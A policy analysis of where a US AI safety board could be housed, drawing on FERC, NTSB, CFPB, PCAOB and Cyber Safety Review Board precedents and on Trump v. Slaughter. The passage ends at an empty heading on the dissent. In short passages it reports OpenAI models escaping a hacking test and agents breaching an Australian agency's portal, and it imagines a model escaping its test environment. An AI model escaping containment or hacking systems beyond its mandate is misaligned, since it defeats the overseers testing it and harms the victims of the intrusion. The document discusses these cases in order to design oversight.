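A member would lose the seat for breaking the conflict-of-interest policy or failing to get a security clearance. During a member's first 60 days, the Commerce Secretary would also decide whether to bar that person from classified information, and anyone barred would lose the seat. On paper, this gives the Secretary a veto over people chosen by the NSA or the Treasury.

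The board's two duties would be to develop a process for determining which capabilities make a model a serious risk and to write best practices. The best practices would cover the format of model cards (the fact sheets that developers publish about their models), cybersecurity, risks from a developer's own staff, and how much money developers should put into safety research.

This makes it an advisory committee, despite the name. If the board concluded that a new model's hacking ability was dangerous, and the developer disagreed and released the model without telling anyone, the board couldn't demand the developer's test results, order it to withdraw the model or fine it. The board would also have no role in registration, pre-release access or enforcement. NIST's director would run the registry and set the procedure for developers to contest registration. The NSA would be entitled to see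 the model before release. If NIST's director found a violation, the director would notify the Attorney General, who would enforce the law.

Its procedures support the same conclusion, because they follow the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which governs panels that advise agencies. The Commerce Secretary would designate a federal officer to help the chair approve the agenda, and would decide when meetings could be closed to the public.

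To turn this board into a regulator, Congress would have to change how its members are appointed as well as give it more powers. Under the Constitution, only the President, a court or the head of a department may appoint officials who exercise significant federal authority, and the most senior ones need Senate confirmation. The directors of NIST, CISA and the NSA don't head departments, and neither does a board that votes on its own replacements, so none of them could appoint members with that authority.

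The board couldn't stop a dangerous release, but its advice could still matter a lot. A court interpreting the bill's capability-based definition of a frontier model would probably look at the board's work.

### The request of 29 September

On 29 September 2026, Warner asked the Senate to pass his other bill, which would create an AI Safety Board in Commerce, by unanimous consent. This procedure lets the Senate pass a bill quickly if nobody objects. According to Warner's office, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked the request by objecting (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

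The timing was poor because bipartisan talks on a Senate AI safety bill had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could introduce one before the November election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). On the same day, AI executives were at the White House for their companies' signing of the Accord. Speaker Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Two days later, Warner said he would keep pushing, although he expected Congress to stay away until after the election.

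The episode is very weak evidence of how many senators support an AI Safety Board, because nobody voted. Senators sometimes make these requests to force an opponent to object in public. Cruz will lose the committee chair when Democrats take the majority in January, but any senator will still be able to block the same request. Without unanimous consent, supporters would normally need 60 votes to end debate.

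### What a host needs

An existing agency is worth using as a host only if it brings something that a new one would lack. Five things matter most:

- **Technical staff:** people who can test a model themselves and notice what a developer's report has left out.
- **Secure facilities:** places to keep a model's weights safe and run secret tests. To check whether a model gives useful help with a nuclear weapon, testers need to know the right answers, which are classified. The questions and the model's replies then have to stay on classified computers.
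- **Existing legal powers:** authority over the companies that the host already holds and has used.
- **Freedom from conflicting aims:** a host that also wants AI companies to sell more has a reason to go easy on them.
- **Speed:** how soon the board could start work after the President signed the bill.

No candidate does well on all five. A rough comparison looks like this:

| Host | Technical staff | Secure facilities | Existing legal powers | Conflicting aims | Speed |
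|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce | Some, in CAISI | Would need to borrow | Export controls | Serious | Fast if it builds on CAISI |
| Energy | Strong, in the laboratories | Excellent | Nuclear secrets, but not AI releases | Moderate | Fast for tests, slower for rules |
| FTC | Mostly lawyers and economists | Weak | Deception and company records | Some | Moderate |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Nuclear engineers | Good, for nuclear work | None over AI | Few | Slow |
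| New agency | None at first | None at first | Only what Congress writes | Few at first | Slowest |

### Commerce

Commerce houses CAISI, the one federal office whose main job is testing frontier models, and CAISI already has agreements with the leading developers. But it is a fragile base. Congress has not formally authorised it, as FedScoop notes, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was able to rebrand it in June 2025 from the Biden-era AI Safety Institute. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* describes CAISI as sidelined and short of resources and talent, and mentions the recent departures of Chris Fall and Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher.

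The post still expresses doubt that a separate new office in Commerce would be better. The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary 180 days to finish three sets of regulations. If finding and vetting an Under Secretary took 60 days and public comment on the drafts took another 60, only 60 days would remain for hiring staff, writing the rules, reading the comments and producing final versions. A board that took over CAISI's staff and agreements would at least have people to start drafting on the first day.

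Commerce can also impose export controls, which developers take seriously. On 12 June 2026, ten days after the President's executive order, the department applied them to frontier AI. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these controls and the administration's other steps since April amount to a licensing system in practice. A bipartisan group of House members asked the department which "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" it had used, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo.

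This counts both for and against Commerce. The department has shown that it will act against a powerful company, and its export officials know how to handle technical secrets. But members of Congress had to write to ask what standard it had applied. Export controls are also a poor substitute for a safety law. They restrict transfers to foreign countries and foreign nationals, so they don't directly address an American company running a dangerous model on its own servers with American staff.

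The strongest argument against Commerce is that its basic job is to promote American business. It helps companies sell abroad, and since 2025 it has run a programme to increase exports of American AI. The Secretary could be about to announce a $20 billion sale of American AI services to a foreign government when the board's testers find that the main model in the deal can escape from its test environment. Under the June draft or the SAFE AI Act, the same Secretary would have the final say.

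Congress could reduce this problem without moving the board. By statute, it could let the board publish its test results without the Secretary's approval and forbid trade officials from taking part in the board's decisions. It could also deny the Secretary any power to direct the board, as it did for the energy commission inside the Department of Energy. None of this would help if the Secretary could still make the final decision on a release.

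The board's position within Commerce also matters. Companies share information with NIST partly because it doesn't regulate them. An engineer might tell a NIST scientist about an embarrassing test result, but would call a lawyer first if that scientist could start a case. Cantwell's framework would use NIST mainly for standards, which suits its skills. If Congress wanted the board to investigate and punish violations, it would make more sense to put that work elsewhere in Commerce and let NIST keep doing the science.

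### Energy

The Department of Energy has by far the best facilities for the most dangerous tests. Its national laboratories include Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, which design and maintain American nuclear weapons. They have thousands of staff with security clearances, some of the world's fastest supercomputers, and long experience of guarding information that could kill many people if it leaked. The department also controls access to nuclear weapons secrets, so any board that wanted to run serious tests of AI's nuclear risks would need its help.

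The Hawley–Blumenthal bill relies on these strengths. It would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days to start the programme, which would include classified testing and jailbreak attempts at least as determined as those models face in the real world. That deadline is ambitious, but more realistic for the Department of Energy than for an agency that would first have to build a secure computing centre.

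Energy is a less obvious choice for the rest of a regulator's work. It writes some binding rules for industry, such as efficiency standards for refrigerators, but it has little experience of regulating software companies. It also has its own conflict of interest, because it has partnered with leading AI developers to speed up science. A laboratory director who needs a developer's newest model for fusion research might not welcome a finding that the model is unsafe. This conflict isn't negligible, but it seems less serious than the one at Commerce, because selling American AI isn't Energy's main purpose.

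The bill treats the Department of Energy's testing role as temporary. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. According to Legisletter, within 360 days of enactment the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan for a permanent system, including proposals for how to structure an agency.

A board in Commerce could also use Energy's laboratories. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the June House draft would have required NIST and Energy to work with federal laboratories and private companies on centres for testing AI security. But the board's tests would compete with the laboratories' own work for machines and staff. If a developer planned to release a model in three weeks and the cleared testers were busy for two months, the board couldn't test the model before its release, even though it had the right to. A statute could avoid this by reserving computing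 time and staff for urgent tests.

### The NSA as tester

S.5061 would solve the facilities problem differently, by having the board meet at NIST while developers give their models to the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center. The NSA has excellent hackers and secure computers, so few agencies could better judge a model's hacking ability. The June executive order also already lets the NSA's director decide which models count as covered.

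But the NSA also gathers intelligence by breaking into foreign systems. If its testers discovered that a new model could exploit an unknown flaw in a widely used router, telling the manufacturer would be safest for the public, but an intelligence officer might prefer to keep the flaw for later use. A regulator that wants to stop a release also has to explain its reasons to the developer and perhaps to a judge, which is much harder when the evidence is classified. The NSA therefore looks more suitable as a laboratory for some of the board's tests than as its host.

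### The independent commissions

None of the nine texts proposes putting the board in the FTC or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but both are worth considering because each already has something Commerce lacks.

The FTC has experience investigating large technology companies, including those that respond to requests with tens of thousands of pages of documents. It can demand records and sue over false claims. But its staff are mostly lawyers and economists, and it has no equivalent of the weapons laboratories, so it would have to build or borrow nearly all the technical capacity.

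The FTC's work on competition could also interfere with the board's. If several developers agreed to delay their next models for safety reasons, FTC lawyers would normally ask whether they were colluding to restrict supply. A board inside the FTC might settle such questions faster, but the agency might also investigate cooperation that the board had encouraged.

The main argument for housing the board in the FTC used to be the agency's independence. That argument is much weaker now that the President has dismissed an FTC commissioner, which led to *Trump v. Slaughter*. The agency's chair also helps lead the White House task force on AI.

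The NRC is an attractive host because it regulates a technology in which accidents are rare but can be catastrophic. Its engineers are used to asking operators to show that a reactor is safe before turning it on, and they know how to keep inspecting it for decades afterwards.

The analogy fails because AI develops and spreads much faster than nuclear power. In May 2025, the President ordered the NRC to speed up by deciding on applications for new reactors within 18 months. An AI developer might release several generations of models in that time. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can also run it in another country within hours, whereas a reactor stays where it was built. The NRC's habits of mind would be useful to an AI board, but the board could get many of them by hiring a few former inspectors.

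### The case for a separate agency

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would create a new Department of AI and ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. One could support either proposal without the other.

The main argument for a separate agency is that it would have one job. Its head would not have to promote exports, run weapons laboratories or break up monopolies. If it did badly, Congress and the public would know whom to blame. An office inside a department is also easy to redirect or neglect. CAISI's new name, its renegotiated agreements and its absence from the July House bill somewhat support this worry.

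Nuclear power provides the best precedent. From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics complained for years that it put promotion first. In 1974, Congress abolished the commission and gave the safety work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, while research and promotion went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. Critics could reasonably object that placing an AI safety board inside an agency that promotes AI would repeat the conflict Congress ended in 1974.

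The usual objection to creating a new agency is that it would take too long. A new agency needs a head, a building, a payroll, secure computers and several hundred people who could earn far more at the companies they would regulate. The Department of Homeland Security opened within months of its 2002 founding law, but mostly by combining 22 existing agencies. There is no comparable set of AI offices to combine. If a new agency took two years to become useful, it would miss several generations of frontier models, and it would still need help from the Department of Energy and the NSA with classified tests.

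A separate department would also be less independent than it seems, because its head would be a cabinet secretary. A president who wanted weak oversight could appoint a weak Secretary of AI as easily as a weak Secretary of Commerce. A single-purpose agency would avoid the conflict with trade promotion but would still face political pressure.

A whole department also faces a political obstacle. The White House told Congress in March not to create a new rulemaking body for AI, and few bills would go against that request more than one creating a department. A board inside Commerce has a better chance of becoming law in 2027, although a presidential veto would still be quite possible.

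The case for starting inside Commerce seems stronger, mainly because CAISI's people and agreements already exist and the most dangerous models may arrive before a new agency could test them. But the conflict with trade promotion is serious enough that Congress should revisit the arrangement. It could borrow an expiry date from the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. For example, the law could let the board begin in Commerce, require an outside review after three years, and end the Secretary's authority over it after five unless Congress voted to keep it. Without an expiry date, supporters of a separate agency would have to persuade Congress to act a second time, probably after something had gone wrong.

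## Boards that already sit inside larger agencies

If Congress puts the board inside Commerce, a few sentences in the statute will determine how much the Secretary can interfere with its work. Congress has written similar provisions before. The five bodies below all work under a larger agency, or once did. Three can bind private companies, and the other two investigate what went wrong and recommend changes.

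### The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale electricity sales between states and approves interstate gas pipelines. According to EBSCO's *U.S. Congress Creates the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, it began work on 1 October 1977 under the same law that created the Department of Energy.

The statute, as published by the U.S. Government Publishing Office (2014), establishes "within the Department an independent regulatory commission". The word "independent" does little by itself, but several more specific clauses give it meaning:

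- **Decisions:** nobody elsewhere in the department may supervise or direct the commission's members or staff, and the Secretary can't review its decisions.
- **Members:** the President nominates five people for five-year terms and the Senate confirms them. No more than three may belong to one party, and all five have the same removal protection as FTC commissioners. (Trump v. Slaughter puts this last protection in serious doubt.)
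- **Staff:** the chair, whom the President picks from among the members, hires and manages the employees. The commission's own lawyers defend it in court, except in the Supreme Court.
- **Money:** the commission's budget goes to Congress as part of the department's, but the Secretary has to show what the commission itself asked for. If it asked for $500 million and the Secretary put in $300 million, Congress would see both numbers.

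Another clause in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Reorganization* (2014) treats the commission as an independent regulatory agency under the law on presidential reorganisation plans. That law let presidents rearrange the government with limited involvement from Congress, but it didn't let them abolish independent regulators. The president's power to reorganise expired in 1984, so the clause matters only if Congress revives that power.

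The Secretary of Energy can propose a rule to the commission, set a reasonable deadline for a decision, and take part in any of its proceedings. In September 2017, Secretary Rick Perry proposed a rule to guarantee income for power plants that kept 90 days of fuel on site, which were mostly coal and nuclear plants. He gave the commission 60 days to act and later added another 30. On 8 January 2018, all five commissioners voted to reject the proposal, although President Trump had appointed four of them.

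This is the best evidence in the five cases that a clause can work as written. The Secretary badly wanted something, asked for it through the proper channel and was refused. A similar clause would let a Commerce Secretary propose that an AI safety board be less strict with models built for export. The board would have to answer by a deadline but could refuse.

However, these clauses restrict the Secretary, not the President. In February 2025, an executive order required independent agencies, including FERC, to send major draft rules to the White House for review. Two months later, Willie Phillips, a Democratic commissioner, left after the White House reportedly asked him to resign.

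### The National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents, has its origins in the Commerce Department. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 gave Commerce the job of finding out why aircraft crashed, according to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*. Commerce also promoted aviation and ran the radio beacons that pilots used to navigate. After a 1935 crash killed Senator Bronson Cutting, a Senate committee blamed the department's aviation bureau. Congress took crash investigations away from Commerce in 1938.

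The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened on 1 April 1967 as part of the new Department of Transportation. Its first 185 employees came from the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had investigated crashes since 1940, according to the State Aviation Journal's *National Transportation Safety Board Marks 50 Years of Saving Lives*. The founding law made the board independent of the Secretary in carrying out its duties, and the NTSB says it was in the department "for administrative purposes". But its funding and administrative support came through the department, according to the encyclopedia entry *National Transportation Safety Board*.

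This arrangement lasted eight years. The main problem was that the same department contained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft and runs air traffic control. Honest crash investigators often have to criticise the FAA. In the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, Congress said that the board's conclusions might be "critical of or adverse to" other agencies, and that no agency could do such work properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from the rest of the government. EBSCO's *National Transportation Safety Board and Forensics* adds that the early board was open to political manipulation. The board left the department on 1 April 1975.

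The 1974 reasoning would apply to some AI incidents. Suppose CAISI tests a model and reports no serious problems, and a month later the model breaks into a hospital network. A proper investigation would have to cover whether CAISI's tests were good enough. If the investigators worked for CAISI's director, or depended on the same Secretary for their budget, they would have a reason to scrutinize the tests less closely.

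Congress also set two procedural rules that help the separated board. The board must send Congress a copy of any budget request when it sends the request to the White House. The Secretary of Transportation must reply within 90 days to each board recommendation addressed to the department and give reasons for rejecting any part of it.

### Investigating is different from ordering

The NTSB can demand evidence, hold hearings and publish its view of what caused an accident, but only the FAA can ground an aircraft. TR News calls recommendations "the focal point" of the board's efforts to improve safety.

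In June 1972, a cargo door blew off a DC-10 airliner over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed, but the pilots managed to land. The NTSB recommended changing the door's lock and adding vents to protect the floor from a sudden loss of pressure. The FAA could have ordered the repairs but accepted an informal arrangement with the manufacturer. In March 1974, another DC-10 lost the same door near Paris, and all 346 people on board died. Making the NTSB fully independent two years earlier wouldn't have fixed this, because it still couldn't have ordered the repairs.

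Most of the board's recommendations have had better results. By its 50th anniversary in 2017, the board had made more than 14,500 recommendations, and over 80 percent had led to favourable action, according to ISHN's *New NTSB video highlights transportation safety advances*. That figure is flattering because it counts an easy change to a training manual the same as a costly redesign. It also doesn't show how long each change took.

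An investigation board has some advantages over a regulator. People may speak more openly to investigators who can't fine them, and federal law keeps the NTSB's reports out of lawsuits for damages. A regulator investigating an accident may also find that it approved what failed, while a board has no past decisions of its own to defend.

We can apply this distinction to the Hugging Face breach in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of a hacking test. An investigation board could obtain the logs, work out how the models reached the outside network and tell every developer how to isolate such tests better. The industry would probably learn less from a regulator, but only a regulator could stop OpenAI from running the test again until it had fixed the isolation.

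Congress could create one board to investigate and another to enforce. If a single board had to do both jobs, it would help to give investigations to a separate team and bar the enforcement staff from using that team's interviews. The enforcement staff would lose some evidence for penalties, but developers would have less reason to keep their engineers quiet.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

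The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes and enforces rules for mortgages, credit cards and other consumer loans. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 created it as an "independent bureau" in the Federal Reserve System, the US central bank.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has even stronger protections from the Federal Reserve, which houses it, than FERC has from the Department of Energy. The Federal Reserve's governors may not intervene in the bureau's investigations, hire or fire its staff, merge it with another part of the system, or delay or block its rules. Each quarter, the Federal Reserve must transfer the amount the bureau's director says it needs, up to a legal limit. Congress doesn't vote on the amount each year.

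The Federal Reserve has largely left the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau alone, as the law intended. The bureau's problems came from its own leadership. The President nominates its single director and, since a 2020 Supreme Court ruling, can dismiss that person at will, so a new president can change the whole leadership in a day.

In January 2018, Mick Mulvaney, acting director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, requested no money from the Federal Reserve and spent the bureau's reserves instead. In February 2025, President Trump dismissed the director, Rohit Chopra, and soon put Russell Vought, the White House budget director, in charge. Vought told staff to stop nearly all their work and declined the next transfer from the Federal Reserve. In April, the bureau tried to lay off about 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 employees, but a federal judge halted the layoffs. In July, Congress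 cut the limit on the bureau's funding by almost half.

The funding clause let the director decide how much to request because its drafters worried that Congress would underfund the bureau. They didn't plan for a director who wanted to do the same. A law for an AI safety board could require a minimum level of staff and testing, so that a hostile leader would at least have to break the law openly. It could also put several members in charge, with terms ending in different years, to slow a takeover.

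### The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board

After accounting frauds destroyed Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. It inspects the firms that audit public companies, writes auditing standards and punishes auditors who break them. It is legally a private non-profit corporation, not a government agency. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, oversees the PCAOB, but the PCAOB is not part of the SEC.

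This structure let the accounting board pay salaries well above the government's, using fees from public companies and brokers. But the SEC appoints the board's five members, approves its budget and every rule before it takes effect, and can reduce or cancel any penalty. The law originally let the SEC remove members only for good cause, but the Supreme Court struck down that limit in 2010.

The SEC has repeatedly used its control over the board. In December 2017, it announced replacements for all the members. In June 2021, it removed the chair, William Duhnke, and invited applications for all five seats. In July 2025, the next chair, Erica Williams, resigned at the request of the SEC's new chair, Paul Atkins. Each change came in the first year of a new administration, so auditors could expect the board's priorities to change with the president.

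Congress nearly abolished the PCAOB in 2025. A provision in that year's tax and spending bill would have moved the board's duties into the SEC and ended the fees that fund it. Supporters argued that the SEC could do the same work without a second organisation. Opponents replied that the SEC had no inspection staff to take over the work, and that foreign governments had made their agreements on auditor inspections with the PCAOB rather than the SEC.

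The House passed the bill by one vote on 22 May 2025. In June, the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, found that the provision broke the limits on what such a budget bill may contain. Keeping it would have required 60 votes, so senators dropped it. Without that budget rule, nothing in the board's own statute would have saved it.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is relevant to AI because some leading developers want a self-regulatory organisation supervised by the government. It shows that such a body can inspect powerful firms and have enough money to hire experts. It also shows that a private body isn't independent when a government agency picks its leaders and approves its rules. If the agency supervising an AI body wanted weak standards, it could refuse to approve strong ones.

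### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board had the weakest legal footing of the five. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, modeled on the NTSB, as PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents* describes. The board sat within the Department of Homeland Security and brought together officials and private experts to study major cyber incidents. Because it rested on an executive order, no statute required anyone to keep its members.

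The board couldn't force companies to give it evidence and couldn't choose its own cases, according to *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026). Only the President, the Homeland Security Secretary or the director of CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, could assign it an incident.

The board was advisory and had no power to punish anyone, but it still produced some tough work. It completed three reviews, on the Log4j software flaw, the Lapsus$ hacking group and a Chinese-linked break-in at Microsoft, one of the government's largest suppliers. In April 2024, it publicly embarrassed Microsoft by concluding that the break-in, which reached the email of senior US officials, succeeded because of a "cascade" of avoidable errors by the company.

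In January 2025, the department dismissed all the members, saying it wanted to cut costs. They were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked group that had hacked American telephone companies. Four Democratic senators asked the department to bring the board back, as ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group* reports. Representative Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, raised a fair concern about the board, however. Hanson quotes him warning that it had "no accountability mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest", and some of its private-sector members worked in the industry it was reviewing. By late November 2026, the department still had not announced any new members.

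DHS drafted a statute that would have fixed some of the board's problems, *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), but Congress never passed it. The bill would have let the board open a review by a two-thirds vote, without waiting for an assignment, and issue subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony). It would also have required the Secretary to appoint someone from each of seven named agencies and a similar number of outsiders, so leaving the board empty would have broken the law.

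But the draft left the Secretary in charge of most things that mattered:

- The Secretary would have appointed every member and chosen the chair, with no limit on dismissing them.
- The Secretary would have assigned the board's permanent staff and managed its conflicts of interest.
- Reports would have gone to the Secretary, who could then share all of a report or only "portions thereof".
- Only the federal members could have voted on subpoenas, with two-thirds of the votes needed. If ten of them voted, four could block one, and all ten would work for agencies under the President.

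Under this law, a Secretary who disliked the Salt Typhoon investigation could have replaced the members with more agreeable people instead of leaving their seats empty. This might have been worse in one respect, because a board's failure is easier to see when its seats are empty.

### The November 2026 review-board bill

On 17 November 2026, Representatives Morgan Luttrell (R-Texas) and Ritchie Torres (D-New York) introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act. Its official title, which Hanson quotes, describes a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA that would look for the root causes of incidents and recommend ways to prevent repeats. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board amid series of tech outages* (DiMolfetta, 2026) connects the proposal to that month's failures at Microsoft, the FAA, JPMorgan Chase and the NSA.

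Officials have not tied any of those outages to hackers. Each organisation explained its own failure, but no federal agency published an account covering all of them. An investigation board could check whether the outages had anything in common, such as a rush to install fixes for flaws that AI had found. Senator Warner suspected this, although Microsoft traced its outage to a defect from July.

The proposed board is more like the NTSB than FERC. Its stated task is to find causes and recommend changes, so it couldn't substitute for an AI safety board that sets rules or stops releases, though it could work alongside one.

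The board's place inside CISA is awkward for the reason Congress gave in 1974, which is that a board may have to investigate the agency it belongs to. CISA issues security advice and helps organisations respond to cyberattacks, so an attack may succeed partly because CISA's advice was wrong or late. CISA is also part of Homeland Security, the department that dismissed the last board's members. A statute would make that harder to repeat, but members would still need secure terms and the right to publish their own reports.

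Senator Ed Markey's September bill would create a five-member Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). The President would nominate the members for five-year terms and the Senate would confirm them, with no more than three from one party. The board would have its own engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts. It could subpoena witnesses and study near misses as well as successful attacks. It would work separately from regulators and would not assign legal fault.

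| | Cyber Safety Review Board (2022–2025) | Markey's bill (September 2026) | ROOT CAUSE Act (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive order | Statute | Statute |
| Relation to a larger agency | Inside Homeland Security | Independent, but coordinates with the Commerce Secretary | Inside CISA |
| Main job | Review incidents and recommend | Investigate AI-led hacks, near misses and gaps in oversight | Find root causes and recommend |
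| Sponsors | None in Congress | One Democrat | A Republican and a Democrat |

Johnson reports that Markey's board would review hacks affecting federal systems or critical infrastructure, so it would still miss some important incidents, such as hacks of foreign governments. In June, OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, an Australian government agency. OpenAI found out in August and, according to the Australian prime minister, sent its findings to a general government inbox on 10 September. The bill would be stronger if it covered any serious hack by a model that an American developer is running, wherever the victim is.

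Both bills went to committee and, like the other AI bills, will lapse when this Congress ends. Robert Silvers, who chaired the old review board, told Newsweek that many people in cybersecurity hope the new Congress will take up the Luttrell–Torres proposal.

### Which clauses made a difference

The table compares what the law said in each case with what happened.

| Body | Who picks its leaders | Can the host block its decisions? | Who controls its money | What happened |
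|---|---|---|---|---|
| FERC | President and Senate | No | Congress, which sees the commission's own request | Rejected its host's proposal in 2018; still in the department |
| NTSB, 1967–1975 | President and Senate | No | Congress, through the department | Congress moved it out |
| CFPB | President and Senate (one director) | No | The director, up to a limit | Host left it alone; a new acting director halted most work in 2025 |
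| PCAOB | SEC | Yes | SEC approves the budget; companies pay | New leaders after each change of president; nearly abolished in 2025 |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | Homeland Security Secretary | It made no binding decisions | The department | Emptied in January 2025 |

FERC and the NTSB have lasted longest. Congress created both by statute, with five members each, fixed terms and a limit on how many members can come from one party. Both can show Congress their original budget requests before anyone else changes them. FERC's statute also explicitly bars the Secretary of Energy from directing its staff or reviewing its decisions, which is probably the most useful clause for an AI board to copy. The NTSB had a similar guarantee in its early years, but that didn't satisfy Congress while the board's budget still came through a department it had to criticise.

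Each of the others lacked something on this list. The review board had no statute, and its members had no secure terms. The PCAOB has a statute but can't make a final rule without the SEC. The CFPB is well protected from its host agency, but one person runs it.

Some evidence suggests that these differences matter. In 2025, the same administration dismissed every member of the review board at once, but at the NTSB it dismissed one member, Alvin Brown, that May, and the remaining members continued investigating crashes. The comparison is imperfect because voters notice plane crashes much more than hacked telephone companies, and a president who stopped crash investigations would face more political backlash.

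Five cases are too few to support a much stronger conclusion. Congress gave strong clauses to bodies that already had powerful supporters, who might have protected them without the clauses. Electricity companies have billions of dollars that depend on predictable decisions from FERC, while many of the companies the CFPB regulates wanted it abolished from the start. The result also depends on when the comparison is made. In 2024, the CFPB would probably have counted as a success, after 13 years of writing rules and fining banks.

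The cases are fairly good evidence that a clear statute can stop a host department from running a board. They are much weaker evidence that a statute can stop a determined president from doing so, especially one who can replace the board's leaders. If an AI safety board were in Commerce, the FERC clauses would keep the Secretary from interfering with it to protect an export deal, but they would not be enough if the President wanted to protect the deal.

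## How much independence the law still allows

FERC's statute keeps the Secretary of Energy from running the commission, but it does little to stop a president from replacing commissioners. Removal protection used to be the main legal obstacle. On 29 June 2026, in Trump v. Slaughter, the Supreme Court struck down the FTC's removal protection for reasons that apply to nearly every other federal regulator. An AI safety board created in 2027 would almost certainly have to work without such protection.

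### Why removal protection mattered

People who can lose their jobs for any reason have a strong incentive to please whoever can fire them. Removal protection weakens that incentive. If an FTC commissioner with this protection voted to sue a company run by the President's friends, the President couldn't lawfully fire the commissioner for it.

Congress gave this protection to the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads, in 1887, and to the FTC in 1914. It wasn't clear that the Constitution allowed it. In Myers v. United States (1926), the Supreme Court ruled that the President could fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent, and described the President's power over executive officials very broadly.

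The Court considered the FTC's protection nine years later. President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey in a one-line letter that gave no cause. Humphrey was a conservative commissioner who had called the agency's work "socialistic propaganda". He died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In Humphrey's Executor v. United States (1935), the Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. It reasoned that the FTC helped Congress by filling in the details of laws and helped the courts by judging cases, so its members didn't use the President's executive power.

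Congress used this ruling heavily. Supreme Court Justice Sonia Sotomayor recounts in her dissent in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that, within weeks of the decision, the House added removal protection to the bill creating the National Labor Relations Board. Dozens of agencies eventually had this protection.

The protection never made an agency fully independent. Presidents still filled vacancies, usually chose the chair and influenced the budget, and the FTC's priorities changed a good deal between administrations. But a new president normally had to wait for members' terms to end before replacing them.

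### Three cases that narrowed it

The Supreme Court started to cut back removal protection in 2010 with Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which let the SEC remove the accounting board's members at will. The parties agreed that the SEC's commissioners were also protected from removal, and the Court objected to two layers of protection between the President and the board.

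In Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that the President could dismiss the bureau's director at will. The ruling depended on the bureau having a single head. Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that Congress could respond by turning the bureau into a commission with several members, which implied that Congress could still protect commissioners from dismissal at will.

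A year later, Collins v. Yellen applied the same rule to the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The agency's defenders had argued that it was less powerful than the consumer bureau, but the Court held that the rule doesn't depend on how much power an agency has. An AI board therefore wouldn't be exempt because it was small or regulated only six companies.

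As Ballotpedia notes, Seila Law and Collins did not overrule Humphrey's Executor. In 2021, a lawyer designing an AI board could still have recommended five members, all with staggered terms and removal protection, and a limit on the number of seats each party could hold.

### Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025, President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities but didn't accuse them of neglect or misconduct. Slaughter won in the lower courts, which considered themselves bound by Humphrey's Executor, but the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3.

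Roberts wrote the majority opinion. Its main argument has four steps:

1. The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one person, the President, who must also see that officials carry out the laws faithfully.
2. The President can't do this alone. Other officials exercise the power on his behalf, so he has to be able to dismiss them.
3. The First Congress agreed in 1789. While creating the Department of Foreign Affairs, the House deleted a clause that said the President could remove its head, because the clause might suggest that the power came from Congress.
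4. FTC commissioners use executive power when they write binding rules, investigate companies and judge cases against them, and sue in federal court. The President can therefore fire them at will.

To reach this result, the Court had to address Humphrey's Executor. Roberts wrote that the decision's reasoning had been weak from the start, because investigating and prosecuting companies is executive work whatever a court calls it. The Court had acknowledged in 1988 that even the powers the FTC had in 1935 would now count as executive. Roberts also found the old rule hard to apply, since judges disagreed about whether it covered every commission or only those balanced between the parties. He did not think Congress's decades of reliance on the rule justified keeping it, because Congress had used it to take power from the President.

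If Congress gave an AI board removal protection anyway, the opinion indicates that the Court would probably strike out the protection and leave the rest of the board's statute in force, as it did with other agencies in earlier cases. The board would probably keep its powers, but the President could remove its members at will.

Congress could try to prevent this by writing that the board loses its powers if a court strikes down its members' protection from being fired. That would be a mistake for an AI board, because a president who wanted no oversight could fire one member, win the lawsuit and get rid of the whole system.

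### The dissent

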